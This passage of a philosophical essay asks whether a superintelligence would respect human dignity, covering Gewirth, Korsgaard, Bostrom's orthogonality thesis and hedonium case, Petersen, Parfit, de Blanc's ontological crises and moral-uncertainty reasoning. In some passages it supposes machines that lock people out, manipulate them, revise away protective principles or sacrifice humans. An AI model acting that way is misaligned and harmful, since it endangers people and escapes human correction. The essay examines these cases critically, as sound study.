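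Gewirth called his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect its own freedom and well-being and those of the people its actions affect. This includes helping people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if the agent can help without comparable loss to itself.

He argued only that every rational agent must think agents have rights, not that agents actually have them. This may disappoint a sceptic about morality, but it would be enough for anyone who wants protection from a superintelligence, because they would care about whether the machine had to agree.

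The difficulty is that "should" in step 3 is ambiguous. Suppose the burglar thinks, "The householder should not interfere with me." He may mean only that her interference would get in his way. Then he can accept that his interference gets in her way too, and carry on. Or he may mean that she has a reason to leave him alone. His need for freedom doesn't show that she has such a reason, though if she did, consistency would require him to admit that he has a reason to leave her alone. The argument needs the weaker meaning to reach step 3 and the stronger one to reach step 5. Korsgaard mentions Gewirth as another philosopher who faces the objection she was trying to avoid.

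Defenders think this objection overlooks what is special about claims that an agent cannot avoid making. But Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the argument, acknowledged in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it had met "widespread scepticism".

### What the computer checked

In 2018 two logicians had a computer check a version of Gewirth's proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from the premises, the definitions and earlier lines. They took three of their main premises from Gewirth:

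- Anyone who acts on a purpose regards it as good.
- Anyone who regards a purpose as good regards whatever they need for it as good.
- Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.

The argument did not go through with these alone. They added, among others:

- Being an agent is an essential property, so an agent counts as one from every perspective.
- If something possible is good for someone as a matter of definition, it ought to happen.
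- If something ought to happen, it also ought to be possible.

A second program then found a situation in which all the premises are true, so they do not contradict each other. The computer confirmed that these premises imply the theorem that, for every perspective, the agent who has it has a right to freedom and well-being. The last step, from "I" to every agent, uses only an ordinary rule of logic and no moral principle, as Gewirth had promised.

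This settles whether the conclusion follows from the premises. But the theorem concerns each agent's right from that agent's own perspective. An egoist can accept this, because he already thinks that you have a claim from your perspective and he has one from his. According to the proof's archive entry, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger variant in April 2019.

The second added premise is a more serious problem because its "ought" isn't assigned to anyone. An egoist will agree that if my freedom is good for me, *I* ought to pursue it, but in the formal version it ought to be the case that I have it. A few lines later, this becomes a duty on everyone else not to interfere. The premise therefore still contains the move that critics reject. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which summarises the project, lists logics of agency as an alternative for future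 work. Such a logic could specify who has each obligation, so an egoist could see exactly where to object.

In the 2018 version, that premise also implies that everything possible is good for everyone, including the loss of their own freedom. In that version's logic, something can be obligatory under a condition only if the condition can be met. The condition here is that the thing is good by definition, which is true either everywhere or nowhere. Because everything possible already counts as good, the later lines of the proof never use the premise that I act for a purpose. The same right would follow for any individual in the model, even one that never acted. The proof is valid, but its premises are much stronger than Gewirth would have wanted to assume.

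Some researchers have hoped that this proof could constrain a superintelligence. Kornai, in *Bounding the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no physical lock could restrain a machine with general intelligence, so any guarantee of safety has to be mathematical, and he looks to Gewirth's argument for one. *Safety without alignment* (2023) argues that if we accept the argument, its principle binds any human or machine that can act and reason, and cites the computer-checked version as progress. But a machine that reasons flawlessly can still reject a premise, and it would probably find the unowned "ought" faster than a human critic would.

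### Declining to be an agent

Both arguments aim to show that an agent is committed to something just by being an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, David Enoch (2006) objects that even if every step were sound, the arguments would not show why anyone should care about being an agent. Chess players must try to checkmate the king, because otherwise they are not playing chess. But that rule doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than a similar game in which kings don't matter. Likewise, someone who learns that agents must value their humanity could answer that he is content to be a "shmagent", a being who does much the same things without that commitment.

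One common reply is that people cannot stop being agents the way they can stop playing chess. Even asking for a reason to be an agent is something an agent does. Two other papers argue that the objection is weaker than it looks. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) says both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's basic norm comes from. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This seems right in other cases. A man who became a father by accident may have had no reason to become one, but he still has a father's reasons to feed his child.

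These replies work better for humans than for machines. No human can choose to be a shmagent, but an engineer might build one. It could plan very well without ever asking whether its goal was worth pursuing, so Korsgaard's argument could not begin. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, holds that present AI systems are not agents in Kant's sense, because they follow rules that come from programming and data instead of giving themselves laws. Sanwoolu thinks developers could still use Kant's ethics to guide such systems. That may be a good idea, but the system would then be following a rule that humans chose for it, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

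Gewirth's argument requires less of an agent than Korsgaard's, since the agent needs only purposes and control over what it does. A machine could therefore qualify more easily, and it would be harder for it to opt out. But the argument would still bind the machine only if it made the claim in step 3. A machine that wants people to keep out of its way can predict what they will do, persuade them or lock them out, without ever thinking that they *should* keep out.

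### Bob's flowers

Even if nobody can prove that an agent must accept the humanity formula, it might be possible to state it exactly enough for a machine to apply. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, wrote definitions of "means" and "end" and turned them into working software. A programmer lists the possible actions, their consequences, the agent's goals, the people who matter morally, and which events affect each person for better or worse. Then:

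- A person is treated as a means if something that affects her helps to cause one of the agent's goals.
- A person is treated as an end if at least one of the agent's goals benefits her and none of them harms her.
- An action is permitted if, for every person *p*, Means(*p*) implies End(*p*).

In their example, Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice pleased will make Celia happy, which is his only goal. Alice's pleasure affects Alice and causes Celia's happiness, so Means(Alice) is true. None of Bob's goals benefits Alice, so End(Alice) is false and the program forbids the gift. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, End(Alice) becomes true and the gift is allowed.

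Nobody is worse off in either version, so a utilitarian would allow both. The result shows that the formula has definite content of its own, which is a good answer to the charge that Kant's principle is empty. The formula also demands more than most readers of Kant would, since it requires someone who takes a taxi to have the driver's earnings among her goals.

The software's answers depend heavily on what the programmer enters. Lindner and Bentzen's program forbids Bob to kill himself to escape severe pain. In their model his goal is death, which they argue cannot benefit him because he will no longer exist. If the programmer instead enters relief from pain as his goal, and counts it as a benefit to him, the program permits the suicide. The retired teacher and the bishop could both use this software and still disagree. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) makes the related criticism that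 the approach rests on an informal and subjective notion of what affects a person.

The hijacked airliner is also a problem for the definition above. The program lets the air force shoot if the model counts only the passengers' deaths as affecting them, since those deaths do not help to save anyone. It forbids the shooting if the model also counts the destruction of the plane as affecting them, because that does save the people in the stadium. Lindner and Bentzen offer a stricter definition, on which an agent uses everyone affected by what its action directly causes. But they count an action as causing a result only if the result would not have happened without it. If the passengers were going to die anyway, the shooting does not cause their deaths, so a model that counts only deaths still permits it. They acknowledge that their account of cause fails in such cases, for example when someone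 shoots a man who has already swallowed poison. The German judges refused to accept that doomed passengers have less protection.

### Infants and the unconscious

The programmer also decides who is on the list of people who matter. Adding a newborn is easy, but the formula doesn't determine whether the child belongs there. To settle that, we have to return to Korsgaard's and Gewirth's arguments, and neither leads to the same answer as human rights law.

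Gewirth's principle covers prospective agents, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include people who can be expected to act in the future. This covers someone asleep or under an anaesthetic, and perhaps a healthy baby. It leaves out the man who will never wake up, and a baby whose illness will kill her before she can act on a purpose. Even the healthy baby is a doubtful case, because step 5 requires me to recognise other beings who can make the same claim as I do for the same reason, and she does not yet have purposes on which to base that claim.

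Gewirth knew that some humans are not full agents. He held that children, people with severe mental disabilities and animals have these rights in proportion to how closely they approach agency. This gives them some rights but abandons the idea that every human being has equal dignity. Gewirth thought all normal adults are equal because they are above the relevant minimum, but a superintelligence might set the minimum higher. It could ask why the line should fall just below an average human. Sangiovanni's objection to thresholds would apply here too.

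Korsgaard's argument has a similar limit if humanity is the capacity for reflective choice. In *Fellow Creatures*, a later lecture about animals, she notes that Kant identified humanity with rational nature. She wants to go further than this, and in the 1992 lectures she had already said that we have obligations to other living things. In *Valuing Our Humanity* she asks whether someone who values her own power of rational choice must think that only rational beings are ends in themselves. If she can extend the argument to every creature that feels, it will protect infants, the woman with dementia on the trolley and many animals, but it still won't protect the man with the paper hat.

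A defender could combine either argument with Sulmasy's idea that an individual shares the worth of its natural kind. The combined argument would cover every human, but nobody has shown that an agent contradicts itself by rejecting Sulmasy's idea. It would therefore lose the one advantage these arguments had over the others.

### Would greater intelligence lead to respect?

Nick Bostrom thinks we should not count on any of this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and it would be no less intelligent for that.

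Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves out any richer idea of reason. So he can accept that there are objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. A machine might still be superb at planning but lack a faculty needed to understand those facts, or it might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.

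Korsgaard could therefore agree with the thesis and say that the sand-counter, though intelligent, is not fully rational. Gewirth disagrees with Bostrom more directly, because he thinks that an agent who denies other agents' rights contradicts itself, and avoiding contradictions is part of planning well. Bostrom even accepts something close to the second step of Gewirth's argument. He expects agents with very different final goals to want some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival, since a machine can't count sand once it is switched off. But the sand-counter has no evident need to go further. It wants humans to leave it alone, and their deaths would serve that aim as well as their sense of duty would.

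The American philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) starts from the fact that most goals are too complicated to program. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples, or clips too small to hold paper, count. The machine would have to work out what its goal is, and Petersen thinks it could do this only by adjusting its beliefs and possible goals until they are coherent.

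He then argues that the machine's search for coherence would extend to the goals of other agents. The machine must cooperate with its future versions, or they will undo its work. But software can copy, split and rewrite itself, so there will be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that continues the same project. The machine will also see that it continues a project of its designers, who wanted paperclips to hold paper and whose goals are connected to other people's. A machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethics.

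Petersen's starting point has held up well, since developers now train language models on examples and human ratings instead of writing their goals by hand. But the training shapes those goals, and the machine need not reason about them. The later steps of the argument are more doubtful. A machine could know what its designers intended without caring, just as a burglar can know that a lockpick was made for honest locksmithing and not care.

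Petersen acknowledges these weaknesses, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He accepts that his argument fails for a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify in advance, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Even his ethical machine might not respect dignity, because it would balance everyone's goals against one another, and his argument doesn't rule out sacrificing one person's goals to fit those of a thousand others.

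In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the philosopher Mathias Risse sees this as an old dispute between Hume and Kant. He explains that if Hume was right that reason does not determine what we value, a superintelligence could have any attitude towards us. If Kant was right, it might be a model of good behaviour, free of the loyalty to small groups that humans inherited from the Stone Age. Risse thinks humans would arguably be rational enough to benefit from Kant's argument, but he notes that many very clever philosophers have rejected it and that we don't know how a superintelligence would see the matter.

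Risse also considers two possibilities that do not depend on Kant. Several superintelligences might fear one another, as people do in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, and accept a common authority, though it is unclear whether humans would benefit. Or a superintelligence might respond appropriately to whatever is valuable, an idea Risse takes from Scanlon, and so respect human brains for the astonishing things they can do. But Risse points out that animals can do astonishing things too, and humans have not usually respected them much.

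Even if reason leads every intelligent being to the same values, humans could still be in danger, because rational beings might all converge on some higher purpose in which humans play no part. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, calls the assumption that convergence would make us safe "illicitly anthropocentric". Korsgaard and Gewirth would have an answer if their disputed steps worked, because they think every agent must value something that humans have.

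### What the argument would require

Suppose someone repaired the step from my capacity to yours. A superintelligence that accepted Gewirth's principle would be obliged not to kill, coerce or deceive people merely to suit its own purposes, and to feed starving people if it could do so without a comparable loss to itself. Most adults would have these large protections. But an agent might accept the principle and still not act on it, as people often do.

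The principle would protect other agents too, including the superintelligence. Risse thinks the Universal Declaration might eventually have to apply to some machines. If so, people who wanted to switch one off would have to justify doing so to a being with the same basic rights as them.

But this is much less than human dignity usually means in law. German law protects the passengers on a hijacked plane absolutely, even if the plane is heading for a full stadium. Under the principle, the passengers and the people in the stadium are all agents with the same right to life, which alone doesn't settle whether a minister may shoot down the plane to save the larger number. Korsgaard leaves a similar gap, because she says in a footnote that our duties to humanity do not always override our other obligations but doesn't explain how to resolve conflicts between them.

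Some humans would also lack this protection. A patient who knows she is being humiliated could complain that the staff had damaged her self-esteem, which Gewirth counts as part of well-being. But the man in the paper hat has no purposes and no freedom to lose. A superintelligence that had followed the argument perfectly could let the two staff members carry on, unless it thought they were wronging his family, who never found out.

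## Would a superintelligence keep the concept or break it into other principles?

A superintelligence that wanted to act rightly, and whose developers had taught it to respect human dignity, might still stop respecting dignity after thinking the matter through. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own if it can work out moral principles, intend to follow them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Human moral progress has depended on the ability to revise principles, but an AI with that ability could also revise the principles that protect us.

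Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) gave an early warning in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* that motives that once made an AI behave well may make it behave catastrophically as it gains knowledge and power. They wanted designers to build systems that would not wish to rewrite their own goals. But a system that cares about what is right, and not only about what it now believes is right, has a good reason to leave its principles open to correction.

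Human philosophers have already made most of the arguments that might lead a superintelligence to give up the concept of dignity. It might distrust the feelings behind inviolable rights, decide that persons are less separate than we think, rank other beings above humans, or find that the correct moral theory doesn't include dignity.

### The man on the footbridge

In a thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say a bystander may pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Far fewer say the bystander may push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person and save five.

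The psychologist Joshua Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), explains the difference by emotion. Our ancestors evolved among people who could hurt one another at close quarters but not by pulling switches. The thought of pushing someone therefore sets off an emotion like an alarm, which feels like a flat "don't", while the thought of the switch leaves us free to weigh one death against five. His argument against inviolable rights goes roughly like this:

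1. Alarm-like emotions cause most of our judgments that nobody may sacrifice one person for others.
2. We have these emotions because they helped our ancestors to spread their genes, and they respond to things that don't matter morally, such as how close the victim is.
3. People readily invent reasons for reactions they cannot explain.
4. Theories of rights are probably invented reasons of this kind, so we should not trust them when they conflict with weighing costs and benefits.

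Greene cites an experiment by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt to show that emotion can make people condemn harmless acts. The researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read the word "often". Many of them then thought there was something wrong with a student who "often picks" topics of broad interest for discussion. "It just seems like he's up to something," one explained. For the third step, Greene gives other cases, such as a hypnotised man who obeyed an instruction to put a lampshade on someone's head. Asked why, the man didn't mention the instruction and said he was trying a little experiment in psychology. Greene also imagines a friend, Alice, who praises her dates for their wit or kindness but only ever likes people who are at least six foot four. We can tell that she is rationalising without checking whether any of them was witty.

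Greene argues that his opponents are not alone in respecting persons, since someone who adds up costs and benefits also respects them by counting everybody's well-being. A superintelligence that agreed with him could therefore keep using the term "human dignity" to mean only that each human counts in the sum, without treating anyone as inviolable.

Some of the evidence has weakened. Greene and his colleagues first reported that people took longer to approve of acts like pushing the man, as if they had to overcome an alarm. They later found no reliable difference after excluding easy cases, such as whether an architect may push a hated boss off a building. Greene has called one detailed critique of his scientific methods "extremely misleading", objecting that it dismissed most of the relevant evidence in footnotes.

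Even perfect evidence about the brain would not fully establish the second step, because no experiment can show which differences between the two cases matter morally. Whoever pushes the man uses his body to stop the trolley, which a follower of Kant thinks matters a great deal. Greene can point to a variant in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that the one person's body again stops the trolley. People tend to approve of pulling the switch there, so their reactions do not reliably follow Kant's rule. But people's hunches about probability are also unreliable, and nobody takes that as an objection to probability theory.

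In a later version of his argument, Greene holds that we should trust conscious reasoning over automatic emotion when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020) criticises this version in *Neurons and normativity*. A superintelligence deciding how to treat billions of less intelligent beings would face an unfamiliar problem. It would also have no evolved emotional reactions of its own, only the record of ours, which it might treat as unreliable.

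Greene admits that it is hard to know where to stop once we start distrusting feelings that evolution explains. He asks whether he should then feel uneasy about loving his own children more than other people's, or stop caring about himself, and he leaves the question open.

### Broken bones

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two principles equally convincing: that each of us should pursue our own good, and that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". He never found a way to choose between them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution gives us a reason to choose the second. Natural selection explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, but not why anyone would believe in complete impartiality towards strangers.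 The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, but it may also let us grasp truths that have no survival value. They conclude that evolution undermines the justification for favouring ourselves but not the justification for impartial concern for welfare.

Sidgwick had already answered Darwin in a similar way. Darwin suggested that if humans had lived like bees, mothers would think it their duty to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick thought this might cast doubt on everyday moral rules, but not on an abstract principle of benevolence.

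Equality, one half of human dignity, does as well on this test as impartial benevolence. It is just as hard to explain by natural selection why anyone would believe that a stranger on another continent has the same worth as their own child. Greene's argument threatens the other half, inviolability, the principle that nobody may sacrifice the stranger for a greater total. A superintelligence that accepted both arguments might therefore keep equality and drop inviolability.

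The best reply is that this kind of debunking undermines too many of our beliefs. Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that a principle of impartial concern for people's good is empty until we know what is good for them. If evolution explains any of our beliefs about value, it explains the belief that pain is bad, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin undermines a belief, we lose our justification for thinking that suffering matters, and an impartial calculation has no goods or harms to count.

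De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in advance that if evolution explains every theory of well-being equally, we can still choose between the theories on other grounds. Kahane thinks this misunderstands debunking. People who learn that they admire their cult leader only because someone brainwashed them should not go back to arguing about which of his qualities is greatest.

A utilitarian can say instead that we know pain is bad from feeling it, whatever made us able to feel it. That is plausible, but a defender of dignity can argue similarly. A prisoner whose guard makes her crawl may feel just as directly that he is wronging her, and it isn't obvious why her experience should be weaker evidence.

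In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which has the same title as the earlier paper, Crisp (2025) defends a weaker principle. He argues that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness, and that no reasonable person could deny this. He is probably right, but other things are not equal when producing more happiness requires killing someone, and Crisp allows that rights might outweigh the principle in such cases.

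### The glass tunnel

Human dignity belongs to persons, so a superintelligence might also give up the concept if it changed its mind about what a person is. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person is only a body and a series of experiences linked by memory, intention and character, with no soul or other extra fact that makes someone the same person throughout life. In a passage that Crisp quotes, Parfit recalls feeling trapped in his own life as if in a glass tunnel. The walls disappeared when he changed his view. "I now live in the open air," he wrote. He still saw a difference between his life and other people's, but a smaller one.

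A visit to the dentist is worthwhile because the person who suffers is the one who benefits later. Rawls objected that utilitarians add up harms and benefits across people as if society were one person, which is like making one man suffer at the dentist's for the sake of another man's teeth. Parfit replied that if the boundaries between lives are less deep than we thought, ignoring them may be less of a mistake. A superintelligence might find this especially convincing if it could copy itself and merge with its copies, since it would know from its own experience that the boundaries between minds can change.

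But Parfit saw that his view could lead in the opposite direction. If a girl of ten has only weak links to the woman of seventy she will become, then making the girl suffer for the old woman's benefit is a little like making one person suffer for another. Someone who accepts this could extend the limits on sacrifice to trade-offs within a life, instead of removing the limits on trade-offs between lives. This would give people more protection than they have now. Parfit thought that these wider limits might also carry less weight, so his view of persons alone does not determine whether people end up safer.

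Korsgaard made a practical reply to Parfit in 1989. She argued that, whatever a person is made of, a human being has one body and can do only one thing at a time, and so has to act as a single agent. The harm that others do to a person also falls on a single individual. If a surgeon takes a healthy patient's heart, all of that patient's experiences end, and no other patient's do. Even if a superintelligence could merge with its copies, it would still have good reason to notice that its patients could not merge with one another.

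Crisp now takes more seriously a Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness, with no self that lasts from one to the next, which goes further than Parfit's view. There would then be no lasting self to have dignity, though a world with more happiness could still be better. But Crisp adds that we would also tend to talk about events and their value instead of actions and reasons. A superintelligence that accepted this view would have to rethink its own aim of acting rightly as well as human dignity.

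### A longer corridor than expected

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used a mathematical model to study what happens to an agent's goal when its central term no longer fits the agent's understanding of the world. Suppose a programmer tells a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and its goal would no longer have a clear meaning.

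De Blanc's solution is to translate the old goal into the new model. Let *U* be the old goal, which gives a value to every state in the old model. Let φ be a map that takes each state in the new model to the states in the old one that it most resembles. The value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)). To find φ, a program searches for the map that lets each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as accurately as possible.

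He tested this on a machine that modelled its world as a corridor with four locations and had the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The machine then learned that there were five locations. The program matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one, so the goal stayed the same. But it could not match the new middle location with any single old one, and treated it as the old second location with a probability of 0.503 and as the old third with a probability of 0.496.

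This matters for dignity because a goal that was all or nothing can end up with values in between after the translation. Suppose the machine had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, which was worth 1 while the others were worth 0. After the translation, the fourth of the five locations is worth 1 and the middle one is worth 0.496.

If a superintelligence translated "person" into terms of connected experiences, any sensible translation would count an ordinary adult, so she would be like the end of the corridor. The permanently unconscious man could be like the middle, and the machine might give him half a person's weight. Inherent dignity has no degrees, so that weight would be something other than dignity, and others could outweigh it.

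The comparison is loose. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would be impractical for large models. The method also preserves the machine's ability to predict, which is not the same as preserving what matters. He suggested studying how humans handle such crises, and our record is fairly encouraging. Many people who stopped believing in souls had once thought murder was wrong because it offended against one. Most still objected to murder and looked for another reason why it was wrong.

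### If humans are not at the top

People who talk about human dignity usually assume that nothing on Earth ranks above a human. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways that could change. Another being might have far more of whatever gives us our moral standing, such as reason or the capacity for joy. It might have a morally important capacity that we can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. Or we might be unable to tell how many individuals to count it as. An AI that splits into a hundred copies and later merges them again might deserve the consideration due to one person, to a hundred, or to some number in between.

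A superintelligence that had learned that dignity comes from reason could easily take the first of these paths. Reason comes in degrees, and a superintelligence would have much more of it than we do, so it might conclude that it has more dignity. Schwitzgebel answers that we don't reason this way about one another. Nobody thinks that a brilliant physicist has a stronger claim not to be killed than her neighbour. We treat everyone above a certain threshold as equal, and a superintelligence above that threshold could be no more than our equal. He sees two ways around this answer. The gap in reason might be so large that it amounts to a difference in kind, or the superintelligence might have the same formal status as us but so much more at stake that its interests usually prevail.

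Sangiovanni's complaint about thresholds applies here, since someone still has to explain why differences above the threshold don't matter. Sulmasy's account avoids the problem of degrees by giving every member of a rational kind the same worth, but it does not prevent a machine from claiming that its own kind is worth more.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues, more optimistically, that human dignity is compatible with the dignity of posthumans, meaning people who use technology to become far healthier and cleverer than any human today. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had warned that ordinary humans may lose the status they now have if we stop treating human dignity as unique. Bostrom compares this fear to believing that there is a fixed amount of moral status, so that extending it to some people must take it from others. History suggests otherwise, since Western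 societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and those who already had that status kept it.

This is a good answer to Fukuyama, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence. The groups in Bostrom's examples had about the same abilities as those who already had full status. He also says we should perhaps decide separately about fetuses, brain-dead patients and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, some of whom depend most on a dignity that does not rest on ability. He treats superintelligent machines as a special case, in which a single being might take over the planet. He writes that its creator would have to make sure it had humane inclinations.

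Humans could also lose a great deal without anyone violating their dignity. Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds might benefit much more than we do from the same resources, and so have stronger claims to state aid. Imagine a winter power shortage in which a government must cut off either 10,000 homes or a data centre that runs a million happy digital people. If those people count equally, the government should cut off the homes, because far fewer people live in them. The residents would lose their heating, though nobody would have used them as a means or denied their worth.

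### An AI told to do what is right

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered giving a machine the goal of doing whatever is morally right and letting it work out what that is. This is attractive because humans disagree about ethics and have made terrible mistakes. He had already written in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006) that if ethics is a matter of thinking well, a superintelligence could easily surpass us at it.

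Bostrom also warned that we might not survive the result. Suppose the true moral theory requires everyone to create as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are an inefficient way to do this, so a machine that correctly followed its instructions would take us apart, along with everything else it could reach. It would rebuild the matter as whatever feels the most pleasure, which he calls hedonium.

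Singer (2015), in *Doing the Most Good*, accepts much of this. He writes that if another form of conscious intelligent life replaced our species, this would not be "in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". For him, the main question about a powerful AI is whether it promotes the well-being of all sentient beings, not whether it is friendly to humans.

Bostrom suggested requiring less of the machine. It would choose, from the morally permissible options, the one humans would prefer if they had thought about it carefully. This helps if morality leaves some choice. If morality requires maximizing pleasure, sparing us is not permissible. For that case, he said he would be inclined to prefer that the machine turn the whole accessible universe into hedonium except the Milky Way, which it would set aside for us. This would leave out only one galaxy among billions.

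One objection is that the other galaxies are irrelevant. The machine would treat them the same way whatever it did here, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way, where keeping the preserve would mean forgoing an enormous amount of pleasure. Someone who thinks morality requires the most pleasure possible cannot justify that loss by pointing to the pleasure elsewhere.

Defenders of dignity can answer Bostrom's warning more directly by arguing that if every human is inviolable, a machine that correctly works out what is right will discover this and leave us alone. The more confident they are in dignity, the less they should fear such a machine. Many would still oppose switching it on. This can be consistent, because they may believe that the moral truth protects humans but doubt that the machine would find it, and nobody could check its reasoning before it acted.

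Bostrom has since moved further from the idea that a good AI must preserve human values. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, alignment in his 2024 work does not limit an AI to preserving the values of any culture, or of humans in general.

### Understanding blasphemy

The concept of dignity may also survive better reasoning. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no description of a thing settles whether it is good. If someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether a particular pleasure is good. Similarly, if someone defines dignity as the capacity for reason, we can still ask why a being with that capacity deserves respect. If Moore was right, no analysis could reduce either dignity or welfare to plain facts, so a superintelligence would have no reason to prefer welfare on that ground.

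John McDowell made a related argument in 1981 about words such as "cruel", which both describe and judge. He doubted that anyone could predict how people would apply such a word to new cases without understanding their moral outlook. "Degrading" seems to be a word like this. Nakedness can be degrading in a hospital corridor but not in a life-drawing class. Someone who tried to replace "degrading" with a list of forbidden acts would have to keep adding to the list, and would decide what to add by asking what was degrading.

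This is a good reason to doubt that a short, precise principle could replace the concept, but a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to keep using it. An atheist can understand "blasphemous" perfectly, and predict what will offend a bishop, without thinking that blasphemy is a reason to avoid anything. Perhaps no list of plain facts captures "blasphemous" either. Similarly, a machine could become the world's best judge of what humans find degrading and regard this only as a fact about humans.

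### Keeping what nobody can restore

A superintelligence that was unsure about dignity would have to decide what to do in the meantime. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the claim that humans have inherent dignity. Let *K* be the loss if it drops the protection and the claim is true, and let *c* be the cost of keeping the protection if the claim is false. Keeping it is the better bet when

*pK* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/(*c* + *K*).

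If wrongly removing the protection would be 99 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, the machine should keep it as long as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that humans have dignity. There is reason to think wrongly removing it would be far worse, because a machine that spares us by mistake can change its policy later but can't bring us back once it has killed us.

Risse gives governments similar advice in a 2026 essay for Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights. He recommends treating rights as side-constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results, wherever the stakes are unequal and irreversible. His examples are loss of liberty, denial of essential benefits, large-scale political manipulation and lethal force. He notes that many moral traditions that otherwise disagree accept that some actions need special justification.

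The argument is strongest when little is lost by waiting. It fits Bostrom's hedonium case well, since the machine could begin with distant galaxies and think about ours for another million years. It doesn't fit the hijacked airliner, where the deaths in the stadium are as permanent as the deaths on the plane. The calculation is also another form of weighing, so it protects people only while *p* is high enough. A machine that became nearly certain that dignity was a mistake would have no reason left to hesitate. And it is unclear how to compare *K*, which measures a violation of dignity, with *c*, which might measure lost pleasure.

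To avoid the last problem, Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. The delegates for dignity might give up nearly everything else, including most of the universe, in return for a ban on killing humans. The delegates for pleasure would probably accept, because they would lose so little.

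### Risse's stalemate

Risse's essay gives another reason to expect dignity to last. He thinks philosophy has reached a "structural stalemate" on its deepest questions, including the foundations of ethics. Several positions remain reasonable, no argument decisively refutes any of them, and sharper definitions do not produce agreement. Kantians and utilitarians, for example, know each other's best arguments and still disagree. If he is right, no argument will soon remove dignity from serious consideration, and officials who treat the question as settled are deceiving themselves. He adds that relying on human rights does not avoid the question, since people who do so still need to say what dignity is and who has it.

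Crisp describes much the same situation and draws a more personal conclusion. He argues that philosophers who disagree with equally capable colleagues should suspend judgment, even if their own view still seems true to them.

Neither point tells us much about a reasoner better than any human. Risse traces the stalemate to the limits of "finite beings". A superintelligence would be finite too, but its limits would be different, and it might find a flaw in a position that no human can refute. Crisp would not be its equal as a reasoner, so it would have little reason to suspend judgment because Crisp disagreed. It might have a reason if other superintelligences disagreed with it.

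How long the stalemate would last depends on what causes it. If the arguments are too long or subtle for us, greater intelligence would end it, as it ends a dispute over a difficult proof. But moral philosophers, unlike mathematicians, don't agree about what counts as a proof. If Kantians and utilitarians disagree because they start from different convictions, a superintelligence would understand the dispute better than we do but still have to choose which convictions to start from. It might also conclude that the question has no answer, in which case it could either keep dignity or give it up. The stalemate is therefore a good reason for humans not to write one theory into law, but defenders of dignity can't assume that a superintelligence would remain in the same stalemate.

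### What the machine holds fixed

A superintelligence might protect people better by breaking dignity into other principles. Canada's Supreme Court removed a burden from people who complained of discrimination when it stopped requiring them to prove that their dignity had been injured. Because Greene distrusts gut reactions, he is less comfortable ignoring starving children far away, who don't trigger them. A superintelligence might replace dignity with separate rules against killing, ridicule, coercion and neglect. If each rule covered every human and no total benefit could override it, people would lose no protection when the word "dignity" was dropped.

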